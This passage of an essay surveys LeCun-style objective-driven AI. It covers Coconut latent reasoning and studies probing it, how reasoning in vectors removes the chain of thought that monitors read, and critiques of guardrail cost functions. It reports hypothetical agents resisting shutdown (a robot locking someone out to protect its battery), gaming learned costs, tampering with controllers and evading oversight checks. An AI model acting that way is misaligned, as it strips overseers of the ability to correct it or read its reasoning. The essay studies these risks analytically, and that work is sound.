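The LCM and VL-JEPA both predict in a representation space, as LeCun proposed. The LCM also has a counterpart to his latent variable, the random noise that determines which of several possible sentences it produces. But neither system has a cost module, takes actions as input, or searches for an output that satisfies an objective. Better captions or summaries from such models are evidence about efficient prediction, but not about LeCun's safety claim.

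The LCM is still autoregressive, but it predicts sentences instead of tokens. A 1,000-token text takes about 53 predictions instead of 1,000, and with a 1% chance of error at each one, LeCun's formula gives a 59% chance of a correct text instead of 0.004%. But a sentence can be wrong in more ways than a token. If the chance of error per sentence is 17%, the same as the chance of at least one error in 19 tokens at 1% each, the advantage disappears.

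Barrault and colleagues ran a small planning experiment. They trained an LCM to predict, at each paragraph break, an extra vector describing the next paragraph's topic, and then to write the paragraph with that vector as input. Llama 3.1 wrote the topic descriptions for training and graded the finished texts. The average coherence score rose from 2.74 to 2.82 out of 5, a statistically significant but small increase. The topic vector resembles a subgoal in a hierarchical JEPA, but the model predicts it like any other sentence, without comparing alternatives. The team suggests that later versions could sample several candidate sentences and score them, which would require a scoring method.

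## Coconut: reasoning in continuous thoughts

In December 2024, the same month as the Large Concept Models paper, another FAIR team released *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar et al., 2024). In its method, Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), a language model works through the steps of a problem as vectors instead of words and writes only the answer.

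Language models usually reason by chain-of-thought, writing out their steps as text before answering. Hao and colleagues argue that most words in such a chain only make it read smoothly while a few require planning, yet the model spends nearly the same computation on each. LeCun makes the same complaint, and Hao and colleagues cite his 2022 paper on why complex problems need planning and search. They also cite brain-imaging studies in which language areas stayed largely inactive while people reasoned.

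### Feeding the hidden state back

Hao and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model from 2019. Each pass through the network ends with a list of 768 numbers, the last hidden state $h_t$. Normally the model turns $h_t$ into a score for every token, picks a token $x_{t+1}$, and looks up that token's vector $e(x_{t+1})$, which becomes the next input $E_{t+1}$. Coconut skips the token and uses the hidden state itself:

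$$\text{written step: } E_{t+1} = e(x_{t+1}) \qquad\qquad \text{latent step: } E_{t+1} = h_t$$

Picking a token discards most of the information in the hidden state. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so one token carries at most 16 bits. If two next steps look equally promising, a model reasoning in text has to choose one, while a vector could in principle carry both. Hao and colleagues call each vector fed back into the model a "continuous thought". A marker after the question switches the model into this mode, and another switches it back to text.

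A small classifier trained to decide when to stop generating thoughts worked about as well as always using the same number, so the team used a fixed number. Coconut therefore uses as much computation on an easy question as on a hard one, a property LeCun objects to in ordinary language models.

### Replacing the written steps

Nobody has examples of good continuous thoughts to train on, so Hao and colleagues started from written solutions. In one example from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, John cuts his grass to 2 inches whenever it reaches 4 inches. The grass grows half an inch a month, each cut costs $100, and the model has to work out how much he pays in a year. The table shows what the model has to produce between the question and the answer, 300, at each stage of training, with two thoughts replacing each written step.

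| Stage | Between question and answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 − 2 = 2, then 2 / 0.5 = 4, then 12 / 4 = 3, then 100 × 3 = 300 |
| 1 | 2 thoughts, then 2 / 0.5 = 4, then 12 / 4 = 3, then 100 × 3 = 300 |
| 2 | 4 thoughts, then 12 / 4 = 3, then 100 × 3 = 300 |
| 3 | 6 thoughts, then 100 × 3 = 300 |
| Last | 6 thoughts |

The loss covers only the text after the thoughts. It trains each thought to help predict that text, without requiring it to encode the step it replaced, so the model could in principle learn a better representation of a step than words provide.

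The training stages are essential. A model trained only on the last stage solved 14.4% of the GSM8K test problems, fewer than a model that answers immediately (16.5%). Coconut therefore still learns its reasoning from written chains. Training is also hard to parallelize, because each thought needs its own pass through the network, which can start only after the previous one finishes.

### Results against written reasoning

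Hao and colleagues also used two logic tests with made-up words. In ProsQA, which they created, the model might be told that Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus and every brimpus is a lempus, mixed in with 20 other statements, and have to decide whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. ProntoQA is similar but has fewer misleading branches.

The table gives accuracy, with the average number of generated tokens in parentheses. Coconut's counts include its six thoughts. The last two rows are controls trained in the same stages as Coconut. One had nothing in place of the removed steps, and the other had "pause" tokens, which give the network extra positions to compute in but do not feed its hidden state back.

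| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain-of-thought | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| Answer only | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Same stages, no thoughts | 21.6% (2.3) | 99.9% (3.0) | 95.5% (8.2) |
| Same stages, pause tokens | 24.1% (2.2) | 100.0% (3.0) | 96.6% (8.2) |

Coconut was almost 20 percentage points more accurate than written reasoning on ProsQA and used fewer than a third as many tokens. It also answered faster on every test, taking 0.09 seconds per GSM8K problem compared with 0.26 for written reasoning. But it was about 9 points less accurate on GSM8K, the only one of the three tests that uses ordinary language and arithmetic.

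Nearly all of Coconut's gain over written reasoning on ProsQA came from its staged training. In the control runs, staged training reached 95.5% without any continuous thoughts and 96.6% with pause tokens in their place. On GSM8K, continuous thoughts scored 10 points higher than pause tokens, but written reasoning was still better. Hao and colleagues accept that the network's computing capacity may not be the bottleneck on the two logic tests.

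The scores themselves are reproducible. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the GPT-2 experiments and got 34.2%, 99.9% and 96.3%.

### Do the thoughts search several branches?

To study how the thoughts work, Hao and colleagues stopped a ProsQA model after one or two thoughts and made it write the next step, which showed the probability it gave each concept. In one problem, the character Alex belongs to four categories. After one thought, the model gave the highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus", not far above the 0.25 of an even split. After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from a different category, "grimpus". A greedy search would have continued from "lempus".

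The Coconut paper compares reasoning in continuous thoughts to breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time. Across the test set, the probabilities were spread over several concepts after the first thought and more concentrated after the second. The model also separated right from wrong branches better when they were close to the end of a chain. Delaying the choice of branch until the search nears the end should therefore help, but a model that writes out its reasoning has to choose as it goes.

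*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), which three of Coconut's authors co-wrote, proves that a network can work this way. In the construction, each thought is a combination of the vectors for every concept reachable so far. Applied to the full version of the question about Tom, it goes like this:

1. The first thought contains terpus and dumpus, the two things that Tom is.
2. The second adds fompus, gerpus, brimpus and lorpus, which all follow from terpus.
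3. The third adds lempus and yerpus.
4. The model compares how strongly lempus and scrompus appear in the last thought and answers "lempus".

According to the theorem, a two-layer transformer can do this for any graph up to a given size, if it has enough thoughts to reach the furthest concept and vectors wide enough for the vocabulary. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. A follow-up, *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), analyzes how training could produce them.

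It is doubtful that the GPT-2 version of Coconut searches in its continuous thoughts. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) repeated the probing on GPT-2 and found the same pattern in the pause-token control, which has no continuous thoughts to hold a search. When they kept the thoughts but mixed up the order of the training stages, the pattern reversed. The apparent search therefore seems to come from the order of training. Any uncertain predictor also produces a spread of probabilities, whether or not it is searching.

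Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, looked at which concept two models favored at each step. The one that wrote out its reasoning favored the correct next concept first and the final answer only at the end, whereas Coconut favored the final answer from the start. They conclude that Coconut works out the answer in a single pass over the question and then copies it from thought to thought.

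They did find signs of search in small networks that had never trained on ordinary text. These networks kept some probability on the wrong branches as well as the right one. They also needed their continuous thoughts. On a simplified ProsQA, a two-layer network scored 94.5% with them and 13.8% without. Width mattered more than depth, as the theorem would suggest. At about 15 million parameters each, a network with two wide layers reached 96.0% and one with twelve narrow layers reached 72.4%.

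Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute the difference to the usual training on next-token prediction. When they fed language models artificial mixtures of several tokens, the last layers settled on one of them, and this tendency grew stronger during pre-training. The result gives some support to LeCun's view that next-token prediction is the wrong foundation, but only where a model needs to keep several options open. The networks that did search were tiny and could do only one task.

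### Removing and swapping the thoughts

If the continuous thoughts contribute to the model's answers, deleting them should lower accuracy. Aswal and colleagues deleted them from trained GPT-2 models at test time. Their tests included CODI, a 2025 method that trains a model's latent steps to match the hidden states of a model that writes out its steps.

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts deleted | GSM8K | GSM8K, thoughts deleted |
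|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Written chain-of-thought | 79.0% | – | 41.9% | – |

Coconut did not need its continuous thoughts on ProsQA, where it had its best result. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found the same in four models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, none of which lost more than one point. On GSM8K, by contrast, Coconut lost most of its accuracy. CODI matched written reasoning on GSM8K, the best result for latent reasoning in these studies, but only for a very small model.

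Deletion is a crude test, because a model can depend on having something in those positions without depending on what it is. *CALR* (2026) reports an example from another system, which compresses images of written reasoning into vectors. Deleting the vectors cut its accuracy from 0.43 to 0.01, but replacing them with vectors from a different problem left it at 0.42, so they held nothing specific to the problem. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that each of four models that reason about images with latent vectors kept roughly the same accuracy under at least one replacement with uninformative vectors.

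Coconut does better than that on arithmetic. Aswal and colleagues recorded the thoughts from one GSM8K problem and inserted them into the model while it worked on another problem with a different answer. This shifted its output toward the first problem's answer more than inserting any other part of the network's activity did, so the thoughts must carry information about the particular problem.

Zhang and colleagues tested larger models and were more critical, calling Coconut's thoughts placeholders. They swapped the intermediate steps between different questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The swap lowered the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 from 75.2% to 37.3% with written reasoning, but only from 71.3% to 69.9% with Coconut. Three other models of similar size showed the same contrast.

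But they had trained these models on ProntoQA, with one pass through the data per stage instead of the five that Hao and colleagues used, and tested them on an exam the thoughts had not been trained for. Their results show that Coconut's thoughts do not automatically become useful on new material. They are weaker evidence about what the thoughts can do on a task the model was trained on.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Coconut encourages shortcuts. They trained a model on questions with an added passage that hinted at the right answer. It scored nearly 100% when the test passage hinted at the right answer, 13% when there was no passage, and almost 0% when the passage hinted at a wrong answer. They attribute the failures to the latent thoughts because errors jumped once training introduced them. However, they did not compare it with a model trained for equally long on the same questions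 with written reasoning, and that model might have learned the same shortcut.

*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) measures how responsive a model's output is to its reasoning chain throughout training, to find when the thoughts stop mattering. For chains of a given length, responsiveness disappeared at the stage where the last written step was removed, or one stage earlier. It stayed high in models that kept writing out their steps. This makes sense because once no written steps remain, the loss covers only the answer, and a shortcut from question to answer satisfies it just as well as a chain of thoughts.

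Changes to the training can prevent this. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) describes a version of Coconut whose training keeps reusing examples from earlier stages and, early on, has the model predict only the next step. This version scored 93.6% on ProsQA, slightly below ordinary Coconut's 97.8%. Adding noise to its thoughts cut its accuracy to about 4%, so it did rely on them.

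### Larger models

Coconut's advantage shrank when Hao and colleagues moved from GPT-2 to newer models. On GSM8K, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) scored 26.0% when it answered directly and 31.7% with Coconut, while Llama 3 (8 billion) scored 42.2% and 43.6%. They gave no figures for written reasoning in these models. They suspect that larger models are harder to switch to latent reasoning because they have had so much training on language, and they expect that beating written reasoning in general would require pre-training in latent space.

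*Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (2025) pairs a base language model with a second network, the coprocessor. Compared with starting Coconut's staged training from the ordinary model, starting it from versions that had already gone through large-scale latent pre-training improved results on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, but worsened them on GSM8K and ProsQA. The researchers suggest that the staged training conflicts with what the networks learned in pre-training.

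Reinforcement learning may work better. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Natasha Butt and colleagues, who used it to train continuous chains that did about as well as written chains on math benchmarks. Rizvi-Martel's group did not examine those models, so it is unclear whether the models use their continuous thoughts to reason.

### What overseers lose

Written reasoning lets people or other AI systems check what a model is doing before it acts. In July 2025, about 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, urged developers to protect this ability. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) points out that models have often announced misbehavior in their reasoning with phrases such as "Let's hack", which an automated monitor can catch.

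Their argument depends on how a transformer works. Within one pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer again only if the model writes a token and reads it back. A long series of dependent steps therefore has to go through the text at some point, and so far models have mostly used words there in their ordinary sense. So on hard tasks, some of the reasoning has to appear where a monitor can read it.

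Coconut takes a second route, feeding the top layer's vector directly back into the bottom layer. Korbak and colleagues cite it as one of the designs that could end monitoring, since a model that reasons this way might never need to put a thought into words. Continuous thoughts are attractive because they allow more steps of computation without the limits of a vocabulary, but for the same reason they leave no written evidence. On ProsQA, this was true even with idle thoughts, because staged training taught the model to answer without writing steps that an overseer could read.

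Written reasoning is an imperfect record. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model can leave out what really drove its answer, and that future models may learn to hide their intentions. They recommend monitoring as an extra layer of safety. They ask developers to

- evaluate how readable their models' reasoning is and publish the results;
- take those results into account when deciding whether to train or release a model;
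- document the decision if they release a model whose new architecture makes its reasoning unreadable.

The paper gives its authors' personal views, not their employers' official positions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) later proposed two measures that any capable language model can apply to a written chain of thought, but not to a list of vectors. One measures whether a reader can follow the chain, and the other measures whether it covers the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

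Researchers can instead try to translate the vectors into words. Hao and colleagues did this for the first thought on a math problem and found intermediate values from the calculation. Aswal and colleagues also found such values, but there were even more of them in the pause-token control than in CODI, though the control solved far fewer problems. They warn of "false interpretability", in which a monitor could read something plausible in a vector while the computation that determines the answer happens elsewhere. They recommend trusting a translation only after changing the vector and confirming that the model's behavior changes as expected.

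Coconut fits awkwardly with a program presented as safe by design. LeCun did not co-write the paper, and its models have no explicit objective, no guardrails and no search for a low-cost plan. Coconut reasons outside language, as LeCun prefers, but drops the text that lets people partly inspect the reasoning of today's language models.

A planner that follows LeCun's blueprint also reasons in vectors, but people can check more of what it does. Its designers wrote the objective, and they can log each candidate plan with its predicted cost and stop an action before the robot carries it out. They can also train a decoder to turn the predicted states into pictures, as the V-JEPA 2 team did. Aswal and colleagues' warning applies to these pictures too, since they show what the decoder can recover from the state and may leave out whatever determined the cost.

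The Coconut and monitorability papers both mention a compromise in which a model reasons partly in words and partly in vectors. Hao and colleagues suggest writing an outline of the solution and filling in the details with continuous thoughts, an approach they expect to be more stable and accurate. Korbak and colleagues propose studying such hybrids because some of the reasoning might stay visible. Neither team tested whether the outline would include the steps a monitor most needs to see.

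## Guardrail objectives and the argument that they make AI safe

People can check a planner's written objective, but LeCun claims more than that. In his slides for a March 2024 lecture at Harvard, he called for systems that are safe by design.

The idea is older than JEPA. In *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) drew an agent with an objective that "drives the system to do what we want", with some parts trainable and others "hardwired and immutable". In his 2023 MIT talk, he separated the fixed guardrail objectives from the task objective, which measures how far the predicted result is from the goal. He has kept the distinction since.

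The task cost applies to the final predicted state, while the guardrail costs apply to every state along the way. With the weights of the 2022 paper, the planner solves

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; T(\hat s_H) + \sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_i w_i\, G_i(\hat s_t)$$

Here $a$ is a sequence of actions, $\hat s_t$ is the state the world model predicts after step $t$, $T$ is the task cost and each $G_i$ is a guardrail. A robot carrying a knife to the table therefore incurs a penalty for passing too close to a person, even if it reaches the right place. LeCun puts guardrails at every level of a hierarchical planner.

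In August 2025, LeCun suggested specific guardrails on LinkedIn in response to Geoffrey Hinton, who had proposed giving AI something like a mother's instincts toward people. LeCun called this a simplified version of his own plan, in which agents pursue the goals people give them "subject to guardrails" (TechSpot, *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*). He thought the essential guardrails were submission to humans and empathy. He also wanted many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*). He compared these built-in guardrails to animal instincts.

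### The case for safety by design

LeCun argues that language models are unsafe because they have no objectives. They imitate their training data, and developers can influence them only indirectly, through more training. Fine-tuning makes harmful answers unlikely for requests that resemble the training examples. An unusual request may still produce a harmful answer, because the model's basic process for generating text has no step that checks the answer against a rule.

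A planner scores every candidate plan before acting, so a rule against hitting people also applies in a building that its designers never thought of. The designers can also add another rule without retraining the world model.

The argument works if all of the following are true:

- The agent acts only on plans that the search has scored.
- The guardrails cover the harms that matter.
- The world model predicts those harms before they happen.
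- The objective ranks safe plans above harmful ones.
- The guardrails keep their meaning as the agent learns.

Designers of a narrow machine, such as a warehouse cart that has a fixed map and must stay out of a marked area, can state the safety rule exactly and test nearly every route. This is much harder with an agent that learns, moves among people and handles tasks nobody has listed.

Developers can also add part of this protection to a language model by running a separate program that checks each answer or proposed action and blocks the bad ones. But the model does not search for an answer that satisfies the check, so a block may leave the user without an answer.

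### Penalties and hard limits

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route across a playground or a detour around it. The short route has a task cost of 2 and a true guardrail cost of 10, because the robot might hit a child. The detour has a task cost of 5 and a guardrail cost of 0. The table shows which route the robot takes if it adds the two costs, and which it takes if it must reject any plan with a predicted guardrail cost above 1.

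| Situation | Total, short route | Total, detour | Choice by total | Choice with a limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model predicts every cost correctly | 2 + 10 = 12 | 5 | Detour | Detour |
| The model predicts the guardrail cost as 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 5 | Short route | Detour |
| Correct predictions, but the detour's task cost is 15 | 2 + 10 = 12 | 15 | Short route | Detour |
| Predicted guardrail cost of 2, with a weight of 10 | 2 + 20 = 22 | 5 | Detour | Detour |
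| The model predicts the guardrail cost as 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 5 | Short route | Short route |

When the model underestimates the danger, the planner picks the unsafe route because its predicted total is lower. The route's true total is 12, but the error shows up only when the robot reaches the playground. If the detour is long, the planner picks the unsafe route even when every prediction is correct, because adding the terms together lets a large enough gain on the task outweigh harm.

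A hard limit prevents this trade, and so does a large enough weight on the guardrail cost if a safe route exists. If the detour costs 15, the robot takes it at any weight above 1.3. But a large weight also magnifies false alarms. If the model wrongly predicts a guardrail cost of 0.5 on the detour, a weight of 100 adds 50 to the detour's total cost and may send the robot somewhere worse.

Hard limits have a similar problem. A learned model rarely predicts exactly zero danger, so a limit of zero could leave the robot with no permitted plan. Standing still is a reasonable fallback for a delivery robot, but it is dangerous for a car in the fast lane.

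LeCun has described guardrails both as penalties and as constraints. His slides on agents define them as terms to minimize, which makes them penalties. His 2025 slide about choosing physics experiments instead lists constraints that the trajectory has to satisfy, and "subject to guardrails" is how engineers normally phrase a constraint. The difference affects how strong a claim "safe by design" can be, because a penalty discourages harm while a constraint forbids it, at least in the model's predictions.

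Guardrails can also conflict. If a robot's owner orders it to hold down a struggling person, submission and empathy favor different actions. Treating both guardrails as hard limits may rule out every plan, and if they are penalties instead, their weights determine whose interests come first. LeCun acknowledged in a public debate that the morality of machines will depend on how people define their goals and guardrails, The Decoder reports.

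### Several possible outcomes

LeCun's slides allow planning for the average or the worst case. Suppose a robot's route through a playground has a cost of 2, plus a guardrail cost of 100 if a child runs in front of the robot, which happens one time in ten. The guardrail cost then averages 10, so the route's total cost is 12 on average and 102 in the worst case. If a detour costs 15, a planner that uses the average goes through the playground, while one that uses the worst case takes the detour.

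Worst-case planning works only if designers decide which outcomes are plausible enough to count. If a car takes a detour because a child might run into the road, a child could also run out on the detour. A planner that considered every conceivable accident would rate every route as terrible.

The planners in RoboJEPA and LeWorldModel predict a single outcome, so they cannot do either. If they predicted the most likely outcome, with no child in the way, the guardrail cost would be 0, and neither a larger weight nor a hard limit would help.

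### What a guardrail measures

A JEPA represents the predicted state as a list of learned numbers, so a fixed guardrail keeps its meaning only if the numbers keep theirs. Suppose the first number is the distance in meters to the nearest person, the second is the robot's speed, and the guardrail adds a penalty whenever the first is below 1. When the robot is half a meter from someone and moving at a speed of 2, the state is (0.5, 2) and the guardrail adds the penalty. If further training swaps the two numbers, the same scene becomes (2, 0.5). The predictions are as good as before, but the guardrail adds no penalty because the first number is now the speed.

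Real representations would probably drift gradually, which could be harder to notice, and nothing in the usual training prevents this. For example, Klindt and colleagues' theorem about LeJEPA determines the embedding only up to a rotation or reflection, so it doesn't rule out swapping two of the embedding's numbers, which is a reflection.

Freezing the encoder, as the V-JEPA 2 team did, prevents the drift, but the agent then cannot learn to recognize anything new. Designers could also connect a guardrail to a distance sensor, which can stop the arm when someone is already too close. But a sensor can't measure a future state, so avoiding a plan that would bring the arm too close still requires the model's prediction.

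### Policies that skip the guardrails

The guardrails apply only when the agent plans. The 2022 blueprint also describes Mode-1, in which the agent acts using a fast policy trained to imitate the planner. This policy doesn't evaluate any objectives, so it avoids people only to the extent that the actions in its training examples did.

If the robot practiced in the mornings, when the playground was empty, the planner would have chosen the short route every time. The policy would learn that route and might take it in the afternoon, when children are there. Its safety would come from its training examples, as a fine-tuned language model's does. Designers could restore the guardrail by simulating and scoring the policy's proposed action before the robot moves, which would take one short simulation instead of thousands.

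The modules may also not keep to their separate roles. In *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, Vendrov (2022) warned that the world model or the configurator could learn policies of its own if developers train the modules together. Some of the agent's behavior would then come from a module meant only to predict or to set weights, where nobody would look for it.

### Byrnes's critique

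Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, published a detailed critique in May 2023, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He focused on the intrinsic cost, the fixed part of the objective, and argued that an agent built from LeCun's brief description of this cost would probably try to escape human control.

His first argument is about the drives LeCun listed, including hunger, pain and curiosity. An agent driven to keep its battery charged has a reason to prevent people from unplugging it. Suppose its cost function assigns 10 to an empty battery and 1 to the effort of locking a door. If the world model predicts that someone is coming to remove the charger, locking that person out gives the lower total cost. An agent with a curiosity drive could likewise look for ways to explore without asking permission. Many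 different goals give an agent the same reasons to gain resources, stay switched on and keep its goals from changing, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence.

Byrnes argued against two easy answers. The first is to leave out those drives, but curiosity may be necessary for learning, and ordinary goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentives. The second is to treat AI systems well, but kindness works on most people because they also have social motives, whereas a sociopath may cooperate only while it benefits them.

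LeCun has long argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that even among humans the smartest are not the ones in charge. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that a clever machine will want power for its own sake, but it does not answer Byrnes, whose example robot locks the door to protect its battery. That robot would have to plan far ahead and choose from a wide range of actions. FAIR's robot planners move a gripper a few steps at a time toward a goal shown in a photograph, so Byrnes's argument applies more to the agents LeCun wants to build than to those he has built.

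Byrnes's second argument is that nobody knows how to write a cost that makes an agent care about people. LeCun mentioned empathy and enjoyment of human company in a few phrases, so Byrnes worked out what the simplest version might look like:

1. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether someone nearby is in pain or is praising the robot.
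2. Developers train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings.
3. They freeze the network and add it to the intrinsic cost.

An agent could score very well by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin, because they would be nearby, free of pain and full of praise. Byrnes did not claim that the agent would necessarily do this, but he saw no strong reason to expect that it wouldn't.

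One reader objected that the intrinsic cost takes the model's representations as input rather than raw video. Byrnes answered that this might make the network more reliable on new scenes but would make labeling harder. If someone is physically comfortable but distressed, the right rating depends on which fact the representation captures, and raters could not easily tell.

Submission to humans is no easier to define. If the cost counts disobeyed orders, the agent can lower the cost by staying where it cannot hear orders.

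### Searching for errors in the cost

His third argument is that planning makes these errors worse. A planner searches for the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so it tends to find whatever the learned cost or the critic wrongly rates as good. Byrnes imagined an agent that discovers that movies of happy people lower its cost, then edits the movies to include strange textures that lower it further. The result would be meaningless to a person but would exploit a flaw in the frozen network.

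Suppose a planner considers $n$ harmful plans that would all beat the safe one if the model overlooked the harm, and that it overlooks the harm in each with probability $e$. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one harmful plan gets through is

$$P = 1 - (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1%, the chance of at least one error is about 10% for 10 plans, 63% for 100 and over 99.99% for 1,000. V-JEPA 2-AC scored 8,000 candidates for every action, though not harmful ones. The formula applies LeCun's argument about compounding errors to plans instead of tokens, and it has the same weakness of assuming that errors are independent. They rarely are, since a model that recognizes a child on one path across the playground will probably recognize the same child on a similar path. Still, a wider search gives errors more chances to affect the outcome, so it can make a planner more capable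 but its guardrails less reliable.

Byrnes discussed penalizing plans that differ too much from the agent's past experience. He thought the idea might have merit but did not know how to make it work, because the obvious versions would also stop the agent from inventing things.

He did not think LeCun's approach was hopeless. Some people are kind, so some arrangement of drives can produce kindness, though it may depend on growing up in a human body among other people. He also found it useful that the world model and the critic are separate, because a researcher knows where each is stored, what it does and how training changes it. His main complaint was that anyone planning to engineer a new intelligent species should not wait until the other details are finished to work out how to make it care about people.

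### Two proposals for making the design safer

Vendrov, writing soon after the 2022 paper and almost a year before Byrnes's critique, was more hopeful about inspecting the agent. He argued that if researchers learn to interpret the world model's hidden states, they can see what the agent intends to do and stop it when its plan would lead to catastrophe. This partly addresses Byrnes's worry, because the check need not rely on the agent's own cost function. But Vendrov granted that a sufficiently powerful agent could learn to get around the check.

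He also expected most of the agent's behavior to emerge from simple drives interacting with a complex world model, so designers could not predict from the drives alone whether it would be safe. He concluded that safety would depend on testing and on the people who deploy the agent, who decide how much power it gets, how far ahead it may plan and how carefully anyone checks its plans. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, might require ten times the resources. The same agent could be safe with one operator and dangerous with another, so its design alone would not guarantee safety.

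Replying to Byrnes in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), Roman Leventov questioned whether complete obedience is desirable, since an obedient robot would be dangerous in the wrong hands. He proposed adding an "Altruism Controller" to track how much social terms and self-interested terms, such as battery power, contribute to each plan. Saving energy would normally dominate when the robot plans an arm movement, and people's welfare when it plans a day. If self-interest had an unusually large influence on the plan for a day, the controller would make the agent think again at a higher level or adjust its settings.

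This could detect the locked door, because the battery would account for nearly the whole plan. It would not detect the heroin, because the faulty network scores that plan as highly social. Leventov conceded that the controller might fail, that the robot might tamper with it, and that the modified design is not provably safe. He added that human feedback training and most other practical methods are not provably safe either.

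He also suggested giving the critic separate components trained to judge whether a plan follows sound ethics, science and reasoning. One commenter replied that he would have no idea what code to write, even if one person's opinion settled every question.

Leventov answered with a longer article, *Aligning an H-JEPA agent via training*, which proposes training LeCun's kind of agent on examples from a language-model system that already behaves well. He later agreed that anyone who had such a system would have little reason to build LeCun's agent. The proposal also loses much of LeCun's original point, because the agent's good conduct would come from a language model.

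In the discussion of Byrnes's critique, Leventov also suggested a way to handle the drift of representations. The upper levels of the world model would learn so slowly that they hardly change within one version of the agent, and perhaps not much in five years, so that the guardrails and people's understanding could keep up. Such an agent would be slow to form new abstract ideas, whereas LeCun defines intelligence by how fast a system learns.

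### The comparison with turbojets

When OpenAI set out in 2023 to solve the alignment problem within four years, LeCun replied on Twitter that engineers make turbojets, cars and rockets reliable by continual refinement, and that nobody simply "solves" their safety. According to Digital Watch, he said in July 2025 that careful engineering and regulation could bring the risk from AI to about that of airplanes.

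The comparison with jet engines supports a weaker claim than "safe by construction". The first jet engines were dangerous, and engineers learned from their failures. By analogy, early guardrails would fail and designers would improve them. That is a sensible plan for household robots, where a failure might break a plate or injure someone and designers can fix the fault in the next model. It is less convincing for an agent that could prevent people from correcting it.

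Unlike an engine, a planner searches, and it may find conditions its inspectors forgot to test just by minimizing its cost. This difference matters little for a robot arm with a small range of movements, but it matters more as the agent's options grow.

LeCun's critics also doubt that people will notice in time which safeguards a system needs. A commenter on *Debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell and more*, a record of a 2019 exchange, wrote that many people think noticing the need for safeguards and adding them will both be easy, while those who work on safeguards think neither will be. The commenter added that this alone does not show who is right, since most people think their own job is hard.

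### The disagreement with Bengio

Bengio thinks the danger comes from goals. He told the World Economic Forum (2026) that today's AI systems "have goals that we did not put in". His alternative, Scientist AI, which the nonprofit research organization LawZero is developing, would estimate how likely a statement is to be true and have no aim except to answer truthfully. In January 2026 he said this research had made him more optimistic by "a big margin" (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*).

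At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, Bengio argued that AI should make predictions without any goal, because goals could give it dangerous drives. He took an idealized human scientist as his model. LeCun, also at the summit, predicted that everyone will manage a staff of intelligent machines that will "do our bidding" (Digital Watch, *Fireside Conversation*, 2026). He rejected Bengio's premise in a post, writing, "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective" (quoted in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*, 2026).

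LeCun and Bengio use "goal" to mean different things. LeCun means an objective that the system minimizes while it runs, which a language model's basic loop lacks. Bengio means whatever a network has picked up in training that makes it act as if it wanted something. A language model with no written objective can still lie or resist shutdown in pursuit of an end that nobody chose, so it can lack a goal in LeCun's sense and have one in Bengio's. As a remedy, LeCun would give the system a written objective, while Bengio would try to remove its goals.

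LeCun's and Bengio's designs are closer than the exchange suggests. LeCun's world model is a predictor without goals, because it is trained only to predict accurately and the goals come from the cost module. Bengio does not rule out agents. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, a talk for ICLR 2026, he proposed using such predictors to monitor untrusted agents and veto any action whose estimated probability of causing harm was too high. In an interview recorded in April 2026, he told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that he could have explained better how his work relates to agency. He also thinks developers could build agents on top of a Scientist AI.

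For the delivery robot, a veto would be a hard limit. If the monitor estimated a 10% chance of hitting a child and the limit were 0.1%, the robot could not cross the playground, however long the detour was. The veto still depends on a learned prediction, and an agent that keeps proposing plans until one passes may find one that the monitor wrongly approves, just as it could exploit errors in LeCun's cost module. A separately trained monitor is safer mainly because it may not share the world model's mistakes.

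A veto of this kind also requires probabilities, and the energies in LeCun's design are not probabilities. To set a limit of 0.1%, designers would have to calibrate the energy against real accidents or near misses.

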